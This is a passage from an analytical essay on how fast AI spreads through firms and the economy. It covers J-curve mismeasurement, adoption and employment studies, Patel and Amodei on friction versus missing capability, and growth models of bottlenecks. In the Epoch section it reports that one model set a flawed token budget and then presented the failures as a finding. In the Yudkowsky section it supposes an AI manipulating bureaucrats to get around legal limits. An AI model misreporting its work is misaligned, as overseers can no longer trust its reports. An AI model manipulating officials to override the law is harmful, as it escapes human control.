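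Some early adopters did not have to wait decades for a return. In North Carolina from 1905 to 1926, manufacturers that electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those that did not, according to *Gains from factory electrification* (2025). The study links the delays to the need for better electricity transmission and better financial markets. Individual firms can evidently benefit for years before enough others do to affect the national figures.

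### The productivity J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) argues that this is normal in the early years of a general-purpose technology, one that is useful across most of the economy and keeps improving. Part of the reason is that statisticians count a firm's purchase of a machine as investment, but the months its staff spend learning to use the machine and redesigning their work around it mostly show up as wages and lower output, even though the firm has gained something of lasting value.

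Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a year. For two years it takes ten of them off production to train colleagues and redesign the work around AI. In the third year the ten return to production, and the 100 workers make 115 units using the new methods.

| Year | Goods produced | Redesign work, valued at cost | Measured productivity | Productivity with redesign counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
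| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 115 | 0 | 115 | about 110 |

The last entry is below 115 because the firm now has an extra input, the know-how worth 20 units that it built up over two years of redesign. If a year's use of that know-how is worth 5 units, the firm is getting 115 units from inputs worth 105, a ratio of about 1.10. The official figures leave out the know-how, so they show a 10% fall in productivity that never happened, followed by a 28% rise when the true rise is about 10%. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like a letter J.

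The distortion can be large. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) estimated that US total factor productivity was 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017 if the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software is counted. If AI follows the same course, firms could be much further along in adopting it than GDP suggests, and the later rise in measured productivity could look sudden to people who had watched only the official numbers.

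Some of the early dip in productivity is real, though. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared American plants in 2017 and 2021 and found that those using AI became less productive at first. Mismeasurement could not fully explain the loss, because production was also disrupted. Half-finished goods piled up, and plants bought robots and shed workers. Early adopters that survived this period later grew faster on average than other plants. A manager who expects such losses has a good reason to wait for competitors to adopt AI first.

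Large companies show a similar pattern in their profits. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) reports that, compared with firms that had not adopted AI, those in the early stages of adoption were 1 to 3% less profitable, while those that had embedded it deeply were around 6% more profitable. It finds no significant link between adoption and revenue per employee. The profit findings are correlations, and profitable firms may simply have more money to spend on AI.

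### How many use it, and how much

By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Most used it only occasionally, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. This use was estimated to raise labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which amounts to assuming that AI makes an assisted hour about 25% more productive. At that rate, AI would have to assist 40% of working hours to raise output per hour by 10%.

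Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely with the survey question. In mid-2025 the US Census Bureau found that about 9% of businesses were using AI to produce goods or services. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 13.5% of firms with at least ten employees used some AI technology in 2024, and 20% in 2025.

The French central bank found much wider use. Its survey, carried out between late February and early April 2026, covered some 7,000 firms with 20 or more employees but excluded shops and wholesalers (Genre and Parpais, 2026). Two-thirds of the firms were using generative AI, from 64% of the smallest to 83% of those with at least 1,000 staff. They used it mainly in support functions, and only 31% of users, or about a fifth of all firms surveyed, had already seen productivity gains. Firms expected larger gains over the next three years. Yet in June the French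 treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) still called adoption by firms modest. Both descriptions are fair if most of these firms use AI for tasks peripheral to their business.

Deep adoption is even rarer. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* puts it at 5.7% in 2025, up from 1% in 2022, and technology companies account for two-thirds of it.

But use can deepen quickly once a firm has started. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff and contractors, examined records from ChatGPT Enterprise, the company's product for organisations. The amount of text the product generated grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among firms that had already adopted it by June 2025, the amount grew about fourfold over the same period.

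However, the amount of text is a weak measure of how much firms have reorganised, because newer models may write more in reply to the same question. Nearly all of the text also came from ordinary chat, not from agents that carry out whole tasks. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that firms are still learning how to fit AI into their work.

### Hours, pay and jobs

The most careful study of what happens after adoption is *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), which surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024. The workers came from 11 occupations that chatbots should affect early, including software developers, accountants, teachers and office clerks. Statistics Denmark linked their answers to official records of pay and hours, so the study could compare how earnings changed for chatbot users and for similar workers who didn't use them.

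Two years after the launch of ChatGPT, the average effect of chatbots on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the study ruled out effects larger than 2%. This held even for people who used chatbots every day.

Employers' actions made a large difference to how much workers used chatbots. Where the employer took no initiative, about 40% of workers had tried a chatbot at work and 7% used one daily. Where the employer encouraged use, supplied a tool and trained people, 93% had tried one and 28% used one daily. Even in those workplaces, only 19% said they saved more than an hour a day. About 17% of chatbot users at workplaces with active initiatives had taken on new tasks because of chatbots, such as checking their output or writing rules for using them.

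So chatbots were changing people's work before they changed their pay. The result is weaker evidence about output, because a clerk who gets more done in the same hours for the same salary doesn't change the records of hours or pay. Humlum and Vestergaard found that 85% of users put the time they saved into other tasks. Their records also stop in December 2024, when AI was far weaker than it is now.

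More recent American data show an effect on workers aged 22 to 25. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP that cover between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of workers in this age group fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier. It comes mostly from less hiring rather than more dismissals, and older workers show no comparable gap.

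They describe this pattern but don't claim it proves that AI is responsible. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller when they control for education and in national surveys. They also find no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in their sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

The Danish study gives further reason for caution, because it found the same decline among young workers in exposed occupations, but firms that had adopted chatbots contributed no more to it than firms that had not. Either something other than AI caused the Danish decline, or AI also affects firms that don't use it, for instance because they expect to need fewer juniors later. The American gap has widened since the Danish data ended, so the two findings may also describe different stages.

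The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but total headcount had not discernibly fallen. Across the euro area, heavier users of AI in manufacturing and services tend to expect faster employment growth, according to an earlier Banque de France note (2026). This doesn't show that AI creates jobs, because firms that plan to expand may also be more likely to invest in AI.

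Computer programming is the clearest case of an industry producing more with fewer people. INSEE (2026), the French statistical office, notes that employment in the sector has turned down over the past two years in both France and the United States, while value added has kept rising. National productivity figures showed no comparable change by late 2025. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics initially estimated that output per hour in the third quarter of that year was 1.9% higher than a year before, close to the average since the Second World War. The doubling test requires output to grow by about 19% a year.

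### Where the electrical precedent may mislead

If AI took as long to spread as electricity did, the friction reply would succeed on almost any forecast of when superintelligence will arrive. But obstacles that are absent or milder for AI caused much of electricity's 40-year delay.

Factories had to wait for power stations and transmission lines, whereas AI reaches offices over existing networks and computers, and a firm can begin with a subscription. A fairer starting date for the comparison might therefore be about 1917, when cheap power was becoming widely available. Productivity then began to rise quickly within a few years, not 40. The later date probably makes the comparison somewhat too favourable to AI, because by 1917 engineers had already spent decades learning how to use motors, and few managers have had even four years with capable chatbots.

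Old equipment is also less of an obstacle in an office. A bank can change how it processes loans without rebuilding its branches. Factories and hospitals are more like the case of electrification, since using AI fully there may require robots, new layouts or new instruments.

The largest difference between AI and the electric motor is that AI can do some of the work needed to adopt it. An AI system can read a company's manuals, write the software that connects it to old databases, draft new procedures and answer the staff's questions about them. These tasks make up much of the unmeasured work in the J-curve, so the dip should become shallower and shorter as AI improves. If the firm in the example needed five people for one year instead of ten people for two, the cost of the change would fall from 20 units to 5, and far more firms would find it worthwhile.

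Managers would still have to decide who loses authority and who is to blame for errors, and the hospital would still need its 30,000 cases. Constant improvement in AI can even be a reason to wait, because a firm that redesigns its claims department around this year's AI may have to do it again next year. An owner who rebuilt a factory around small motors in 1922 could expect the layout to last.

New firms can avoid much of this, because they have nothing to reorganise. David and Wright stress that the gains of the 1920s came partly from building new plants. Chatterji and colleagues cite research by Kim and Koning which found that start-ups built around AI are smaller and have fewer layers of management than comparable firms. Established companies that adopt slowly could lose customers to such rivals, though the rivals would also need time to win them.

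By one measure, AI is spreading faster than personal computers did. Generative AI reached 40% of American adults within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor object that computers cost far more and that their owners may have used them for more hours.

None of this determines *d* precisely. For an ordinary established firm, a few years to reorganise seems more plausible than a few months or 40 years. That would be long enough to support the friction reply if superintelligence followed intermediate AI within a year or two. But the firms that design chips and write software matter more than the average firm, and they are likely to reorganise well before it does. Among American public companies, the early adopters of ChatGPT Enterprise were larger than the rest and spent more heavily on research and development.

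## Is slow uptake due to friction or to missing capability?

A firm that buys an AI subscription and then changes little may be slow to reorganise, or it may have found that the AI can't do much of the firm's work. Adoption surveys rarely separate the two. The distinction matters for the friction reply because the delay *d* starts only when intermediate AI exists. If today's models could already transform offices, the lag since ChatGPT appeared is part of *d*, and stronger models may face a similar lag. If they couldn't, *d* hasn't started, and slow uptake so far is little evidence of how fast a better model would spread.

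Even if missing capability explains slow uptake, the continuity argument could still fail. In a 2018 post, *arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano bases the case for a slow takeoff partly on the claim that "a crappier AGI would have almost as big an impact". That claim is false if AI does little for the economy until it has nearly every human ability. The world could then look ordinary until late in AI's development, even if nothing slowed deployment.

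### The immigrant argument

A common explanation for AI's modest effect on most firms is that technology takes a long time to spread. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, calls this "cope" (a comforting excuse). He thinks the models lack the abilities they would need to be valuable across the economy, and that people use this explanation to gloss over the problem.

He quotes Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who asks how skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants join an economy immediately. Byrnes argues that AGI will be able to do whatever they do. An immigrant engineer reads the files, asks her colleagues questions and works out what the job requires, without needing her employer to rebuild the office around her.

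Patel thinks AI should be easier to take on than a human employee. It could read all of a company's messages and documents in minutes and absorb whatever the company's other AI workers had learned. Hiring people is also risky, because good applicants are hard to tell from bad ones and a bad hire is costly, whereas an employer who had vetted one copy of a model could start more. Companies hire people all the time anyway. Patel therefore argues that if models matched human workers, firms would be spending trillions of dollars a year on them, since knowledge workers earn tens of trillions in wages.

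He puts the AI companies' actual revenue four orders of magnitude below that level. That gap looks overstated, because Anthropic alone was taking in about $10 billion a year by the start of 2026, a three-thousandth of $30 trillion, and the industry as a whole was taking in more. But even a gap of roughly a thousandfold is hard to explain by slow procurement.

Patel thinks AI models lack the ability to learn on the job. At a dinner, a biologist told him that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and easy to train a model for. Patel argues that it wouldn't be worth building one training pipeline for the way a single laboratory prepares its slides and another for the next small task, when a person can learn each from a little feedback. He also points out that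 AI companies pay for practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or Excel, which would be pointless if the models were about to learn such things by themselves.

The analogy with immigrants is weaker where the law restricts who can do a job. Immigrant doctors often can't practise until they requalify, so a worker with every human ability could still be kept out by licensing rules. But the analogy does show a weakness in the comparison with electric motors. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings to get the full benefit of small motors, whereas a worker who fits an existing job is useful without any redesign.

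A bigger limitation is that Byrnes is talking about AGI, whereas the continuity argument needs weaker systems to spread. An AI that excels at some tasks and fails at others isn't much like an immigrant. Its colleagues have to find out where it fails and arrange their work around the gaps, and that kind of reorganisation takes firms years. The immigrant argument supports a short *d* for AI that has nearly closed those gaps, but is much less relevant to earlier systems.

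### Amodei's answer

When Patel put this view to Amodei in February 2026, Amodei replied that diffusion is real but will be much faster than for any earlier technology. He described one steep exponential curve for the models' abilities, followed by another for their spread through the economy.

His evidence was Anthropic's revenue, which grew from zero to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. It grew by another few billion in January 2026. He guessed that growth would slow somewhat during the year. He was trying to speed it up, but large companies' purchasing procedures kept holding it back.

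An individual developer can set up Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in very little time. In a large company, lawyers have to review it, and security and compliance staff have to approve it. Senior managers, who may not work closely with AI, have to understand why it would be worth spending $50 million on, then explain this to people two levels below them. Someone has to plan the rollout to 3,000 developers. After that, permissions may need changing, or an old program that checks code before release may need rewriting, which the model can do once a person tells it to.

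Amodei attributes slow uptake partly to missing capability, even though he sells the product and so has a reason to blame customers' procedures instead. He said that AGI had not arrived and that models were still not reliable enough at operating a computer, which was itself blocking deployment.

He forecasts the two delays separately. He had a hunch, at roughly even odds, that a "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within one to three years. Trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one or two years later, or five at most. Robotics might add another year or two. If revenue is a fair proxy for impact, *d* is one or two years for very strong AI, compared with the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

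Even a year or two of uncertainty limits how much computing power Anthropic can risk buying, because it has to commit to data centres one or two years ahead. If revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would go from $10 billion at the start of 2026 to $100 billion at the end of the year and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Anthropic could then afford $1 trillion of computing power a year. But Amodei said that if it signed for that much and revenue came to only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. With fivefold growth a year, revenue would be $250 billion, a quarter of what Anthropic had committed to spend.

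Patel found this hard to square with Amodei's forecasts. He said that if JPMorgan or Moderna didn't want the geniuses, the geniuses could start their own companies, or the developer could have them do AI research. Amodei answered that the geniuses might arrive in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027, and the company would have gone bankrupt by then. His worry is about when the capability will arrive, so Anthropic's caution is only partly evidence of friction. But it also shows how slow adoption could add to *s*, the delay on the path to superintelligence, because a developer with fewer paying customers can buy fewer chips.

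### Testing the two explanations

Comparing people who do similar work and have access to the same model can help separate friction from missing capability. Amodei sees no reason why a developer at a large enterprise shouldn't take up Claude Code as quickly as a developer at a start-up, yet large enterprises adopt it many months later. Because the software is the same and the work is similar, friction must explain most of that difference. In the Danish survey, far more people used chatbots where their employer encouraged it, which also suggests friction. For programming tools, at least, friction seems to add months of delay rather than decades.

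The opposite test is to find an organisation that is eager to use AI and see whether the AI is good enough. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, did something close to this when it gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch graded AI models' work against the standard it sets for its employees. The two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. At 65%, a manager would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

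Better procurement wouldn't fix these errors. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget (the amount of text they could produce), so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart too cluttered to read easily.

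A second round in November included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they chose their own output over better human work. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in about a month.

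So missing capability is part of the explanation, at least for open-ended research. But Epoch's standard is high. A draft that meets 82% of the requirements can still save time if a person can quickly find and fix the rest, and much office work is less demanding than Epoch's. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026), a business professor who had early access to Fable 5.2, asks whether it is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He answers "almost", because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He adds that most jobs involve more than using a computer.

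Epoch had to drop a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. One small task in one keen organisation isn't much evidence, but it suggests that *d* can be very short when a model is good enough and nobody needs persuading to use it.

Hong and colleagues expect more tasks to switch from human to machine in this way. If they switch one at a time, AI's total impact can grow fairly smoothly, even though each switch is abrupt. But if most tasks require a single ability that AI lacks, such as learning on the job, they could all switch at nearly the same time, and weaker AI would have had little effect beforehand. Patel expects that ability to develop gradually. He thinks some company will make initial progress, others will soon copy it, and reaching human level may take another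 five to ten years. But he thinks the impact could be explosive once models match the very best people, because those people contribute a disproportionate share of the value in knowledge work.

Price can also limit uptake. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) observes that Fable 5.2 already costs too much to be worth using for many tasks. A firm that passes up the best model because of its price isn't being slow, and a more capable model at a higher price wouldn't change its decision.

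### Software and other office work

Software development should show what AI can do when there is little friction. Programmers face few legal restrictions on how they work, and they can check much of the code by running it. As Patel pointed out to Amodei, the existing code also records much of what a new employee would take months to learn, and a model can read it in one go.

Even in coding, the gains in early 2026 were modest. Amodei estimated that coding models gave a total speed-up of 15 to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. Anthropic has a strong incentive to use its own models fully, so its paperwork can't explain much of why the gain was so small. Patel cited a study in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI but got about 20% less done, and he asked why there had been no surge of new software.

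Amodei replied that the gains inside Anthropic were unambiguous, and that the company was under too much commercial pressure to fool itself about them. Earlier in the interview he had distinguished writing 90% of the lines of code from doing 90% of an engineer's job. A model may write 90% of the lines while people still do most of the testing, set up the computing environment and write the memos. Doing 90% of the job is much harder, and even then engineers would have new, higher-level work.

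Later in the year, engineers completed projects that suggest much larger gains. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude took 11 days to move Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to another programming language. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), in the newsletter Engineer's Codex, reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, as more than 800,000 lines of code. One engineer, backed by a team, did most of the work. He put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

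These are close to ideal cases. The old program shows what the new one must do, and engineers can compare the two. Both projects took place inside companies that wanted AI programming to succeed, since Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025 and GitHub sells Copilot. They are good evidence that adoption can take weeks or months when the AI is capable and the organisation is willing, but poor evidence about the average firm's IT department.

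Lighter regulation can't account for software's lead over other office work. Shulman found sales and marketing nearly as free of regulation as software, yet Patel singled out coding as the exception when he wrote that AI wasn't yet providing lots of value across firms. Software is probably ahead because its output is easier to check. AI companies can train a model more easily on tasks with a clear right answer, which makes it more capable, and customers can trust the output sooner, which reduces friction. Hong and colleagues likewise found the models better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that call for judgment. Software's lead therefore comes from both greater capability and less friction, and nobody has cleanly measured how much each contributes.

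### Does the lag shrink as AI improves?

Christiano claimed in 2018 that deployment lags shrink gradually as AI improves. Shulman gave a reason in 2021. He expected AI's economic impact to grow more than proportionally because later AI "can better manage its own introduction". Early systems need people to install them and to do the parts of the job the AI can't, while better systems need less human help with both.

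How far the lag can fall depends on what causes it. Suppose part of the lag is integration work, which AI can speed up, and the rest is human decisions and legal waiting, which it can't. The table uses invented figures, in years.

| Use of AI | Integration work | Human decisions | Legal waiting | Total lag now | Total lag if AI does integration ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding at a start-up | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
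| Office work at a large retailer | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1.3 |
| A new drug | 1 | 1 | 6 | 8 | 7.1 |

The retailer's lag falls by two-thirds, while the drug's falls by about a tenth. The retailer's managers might also decide faster if the product were better. Amodei told Patel that many enterprises were taking shortcuts in their usual procurement process to get Claude Code, and were moving much faster than when Anthropic had tried to sell them plain access to its models. Amodei's company sells the product, but he describes the same kind of customer buying a more useful product with less delay, as we would expect if Christiano's claim is right.

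Yudkowsky's reply concerns legal lags. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he attributes deployment lag largely to slow adoption, regulation and "bureaucratic sclerosis across companies and countries". He argues that an AI that can design a self-driving car still can't put it on the road unless it can also manipulate the minds of bureaucrats. He advises against giving it that ability, which he considers the most dangerous one for an AI that its makers want to control. On this view, legal lags vanish all at once when an AI becomes powerful enough to ignore them, rather than shrinking gradually.

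Machine translation partly supports his view. In 2021 he told Shulman that he wouldn't be shocked if the next big language model made universal translation possible, but would be much more impressed if this led to significantly more labour mobility. Machine translation has since become very good, but this has not led rich countries to open their borders.

But Yudkowsky treats companies and countries as if they were equally rigid. A company that delays can lose customers to a competitor, and its managers can waive their own rules in an afternoon, as some of Anthropic's customers apparently did. A legislature is under less pressure and has more people to satisfy. Legal delays can also shrink, as when the FDA began approving updates to medical devices in advance, but that depends much more on politics than on the AI's capability. His argument is strong for drugs and housing but weak for office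 work, software and logistics, where most of the delay is inside firms.

For those sectors, Christiano's claim that the lag shrinks is not enough by itself, because most of the shrinking has to happen early. Suppose that superintelligence is three years away and that AI currently takes five years to spread. If the lag falls to zero at a steady rate over those three years, no system spreads in time. After one year, for example, the lag is still 3.3 years and only two years remain. If the lag instead halves every six months, it is down to 1.25 years after one year, and a system released then spreads nine months before superintelligence arrives.

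Shulman's own forecast makes this condition hard to meet. He thought that AI at a broadly human level would lead to an intelligence explosion within a year. That leaves little time to deploy the systems best able to manage their own introduction. He expected AI with worse general intelligence, but with advantages such as huge experience, to create a great deal of economic value before that point. Those systems would still need a good deal of human help to spread.

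## How much can the tasks AI does not do hold down total output?

Yudkowsky expected GDP to stay on trend because of bottlenecks as well as regulation. Even if every willing firm adopted a capable AI within a year, total output might rise only modestly, because most products take many kinds of work and the AI would do only some of them. A bottleneck limits how much a given AI can add to output, however long people have to use it.

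In Shulman and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky pointed out that Amazon couldn't ship ten times as much if its warehouse costs fell tenfold, because it would still need goods, vans and customers with money to spend. Shulman answered that Amazon had increased its sales faster than it had cut its logistics costs, and still had a lot of market share to win. He may well be right about Amazon, but sales it takes from other shops add little to total output.

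Economists also call bottlenecks weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, explains the idea through the space shuttle Challenger. Challenger exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made some rubber seals brittle, and better engines or computers wouldn't have saved it.

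Bottlenecks shift spending toward sectors where productivity grows slowly, an effect called cost disease or the Baumol effect. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, host Rob Wiblin illustrates it with farming. In 1800 people spent most of their income on food, so better farming made them much richer. Farms then became so productive that food is now a small part of spending, and further improvement adds much less. Schools and hospitals improved far more slowly but have to pay wages that compete with those in other industries, so their relative prices rose and they now take a larger share of income.

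### A formula for bottlenecks

Growth economists usually describe this with a formula that combines different kinds of work into total output. Its simplest version divides all work into tasks that AI does and tasks that it doesn't:

Y = [a·A^ρ + (1−a)·H^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Y is total output, A is the output of the tasks AI does, H is the output of the rest, and a is the weight of the automated tasks. If A and H both start at 1, Y also starts at 1, and a is the initial share of spending on the automated tasks.

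The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra output of one kind makes up for a shortage of the other. If σ is 1 or more, unlimited output from the tasks AI does makes total output unlimited. If σ is below 1, both kinds of task are essential, and as σ approaches zero, more of one becomes useless without more of the other, as with left and right shoes.

With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to Y = 1/(a/A + (1−a)/H). Suppose the automated tasks start as half the economy (a = 0.5), and AI keeps increasing their output while H stays at 1.

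| Output of automated tasks (A) | Total output (Y) | Share of spending on automated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 9% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% |
| Unlimited | 2 | 0% |

A tenfold increase in A raises total output by 82%. Any further increase adds at most another 10%, because Y can't exceed 2. The last column shows the cost disease, in which the tasks AI does best become so cheap that almost no spending goes to them. It would therefore be hard to tell from GDP whether AI had made half of all work ten times or ten thousand times as productive.

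The limit depends heavily on how much of the economy AI covers. Unlimited A raises total output to only 1.25 times its starting level if the automated tasks start as 20% of the economy, but to 10 times if they start as 90%.

### Where the displaced workers go

These limits assume that people do nothing useful after AI takes over their work. If AI does half of the work and everyone it displaces moves to the other half, H doubles and the limit rises from 2 to 4. If AI does 90%, ten times as many people can work on the remaining tenth, and the limit rises from 10 to 100.

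Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, get the same hundredfold increase when a tenth of tasks are not automated. They think an increase that large would probably bring explosive growth, which they define as more than 30% a year, unless the increase took much longer than a decade.

They also give reasons to distrust the number. They had no good evidence about how many tasks would be left, and the calculation assumes unlimited AI labour. But they estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated workers. If AI could supply only nine times as much work as people do on each task, output would rise at most tenfold, even if AI could do every task.

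Moving workers to new tasks takes time too. A redundant bookkeeper would need training, and perhaps a licence, to work as an electrician. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI could affect the world economy, assumes by default that workers move at once to whatever tasks remain, which Epoch AI describes as relatively aggressive. The alternative assumption, which it describes as extremely conservative, is that they never move. The conservative assumption would be closer to the truth soon after intermediate AI arrives, when few people have had time to retrain, than a decade later.

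### When the law closes a sector

In the formula, a task that people still do counts towards H whether AI can't do it or the law forbids it. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), which models rapid AI adoption, sets one ceiling on automation to cover both work that regulations reserve for people and work that needs physical manipulation or social judgment. Erdil and Besiroglu likewise describe a ban on unsupervised AI in courtrooms or hospitals as an artificial bottleneck.

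Suppose the law keeps AI out of a third of the economy, about the combined size of the sectors where Dourado finds the rules binding. Suppose also that AI could do the same fraction of the work inside those sectors as outside them. With σ = 0.5 and nobody changing jobs, the limits are as follows.

| Share of all work AI is able to do | Limit on output if no sector is closed | Limit if a third of the economy is closed |
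|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.43 | 1.25 |
| 60% | 2.5 | 1.67 |
| 90% | 10 | 2.5 |
| 100% | None | 3 |

The same law holds down output only a little while AI is weak and a great deal once AI is strong. This supports the friction reply, because closed sectors would hide more and more of what AI could do. But the gain from repealing the law grows too. When AI can do 90% of the work, opening the closed third would quadruple the limit on output.

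A legal bottleneck also limits output less than a technical one. A doctor who checks an AI's advice can treat more patients, which raises H without breaking any rule. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that bans on AI partly fit the cost-disease framework but work through a distinctive mechanism.

Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth, because the gains from AI would give governments strong reasons to allow it. They cite England, which from the 1780s tried to keep its industrial technology at home by banning skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery. Smugglers got both out anyway, and Parliament had abandoned the bans by the 1840s.

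This is good evidence that restrictions on a valuable technology eventually fail. But Erdil and Besiroglu ask whether regulation could hold growth near its historical rate for several decades, and they accept that it may delay AI's impact. For the friction reply to work, the delay only has to last as long as the gap between intermediate AI and superintelligence, which could be a few years.

### What the growth models assume

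Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones gave the argument its modern form in a paper that first circulated in 2017. Their model assumes tasks are hard to substitute for one another (σ below 1) and doesn't treat physical work separately. Even when machines do nearly everything, the few remaining tasks can limit growth. But growth can explode if AI fully automates both production and research.

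Later work quantifies this, and the results depend heavily on the choice of σ. A preliminary March draft of Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) uses 0.3. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critical blog post from July, gives Jones and Tonetti's figure as 0.2. *GATE* has a default of about 0.6. The next table applies each value to the simple formula, assuming unlimited output from AI.

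| σ | Used by | AI does half, nobody moves | AI does half, everyone moves | AI does 90%, nobody moves | AI does 90%, everyone moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Jones and Tonetti, according to Bayesian Investor | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 18 |
| 0.3 | Jones and Tonetti, March draft | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | The examples above | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.6 | GATE | 2.9 | 5.8 | 35 | 345 |

In GATE itself, σ applies only to labour tasks, which then combine with buildings and machines. Output would therefore rise by less than the last row shows until investment caught up. Even so, the table's figures for an AI that does 90% of the work range from 1.8 to 345, so someone who expects AI to do nearly everything could still expect either a mild boom or an explosion in output.

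Economists can't observe σ for tasks directly, so they start from estimates of how easily capital and labour replace each other. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies that favours 0.3, and newer work that finds 0.4 to 0.7. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range from 0.45 to 0.87, and GATE takes its default from the same research group's estimates. Jones and Tonetti argue that such figures are an upper bound for tasks, because firms can also respond to rising wages by handing more tasks to machines. This makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks themselves are.

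They also note that computing power has grown enormously since 2000, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% to 3.0%. If σ were above 1, the share should have risen. This is decent evidence that σ is below 1, but it doesn't show whether σ is 0.2 or 0.6.

### Physical work

One plausible form of intermediate AI can do all office work but has no capable robots. Jones and Tonetti calculate the effect on GDP in almost exactly this case. About two-thirds of GDP goes to labour, and they suppose that half of that pays for cognitive work. If AI made this third of the economy infinitely productive, GDP would rise by only about 18%. If AI did this only for software, which is about 2% of GDP, GDP would rise by 2% at σ = 0.5 and by less at σ = 0.3.

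*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) reaches a similar figure by a different route. According to Conversable Economist, cognitive labour makes up half of all inputs in the paper, and replacing all of it raises GDP by 19%. The formula gives the same result at σ = 0.2.

A gain of 18% spread over ten years would add about 1.7 percentage points a year to growth. That would be noticeable but far below the growth that Christiano's argument predicts. But the calculation holds the rest of the economy fixed. It leaves out displaced office workers taking other jobs, and AI helping people do manual work better or design robots.

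Bayesian Investor and Jones disagree about robots. Bayesian Investor predicts that robots will do general labour as well as a typical person by around the end of this decade. It expects that once people are no longer the weak links, σ for human tasks will stop mattering and growth will reach at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. Jones and Tonetti think people will keep some tasks for several decades, such as helping a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten class.

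This disagreement is mostly about when robots will arrive, since growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model once machines do every task. GATE doesn't separate manual from cognitive tasks, and Erdil and Besiroglu leave the cost of robots out of their main estimate of what an AI worker would cost. So the high growth rates in both models are a poor guide to the effects of AI that can only do office work.

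### How fast the weak links disappear

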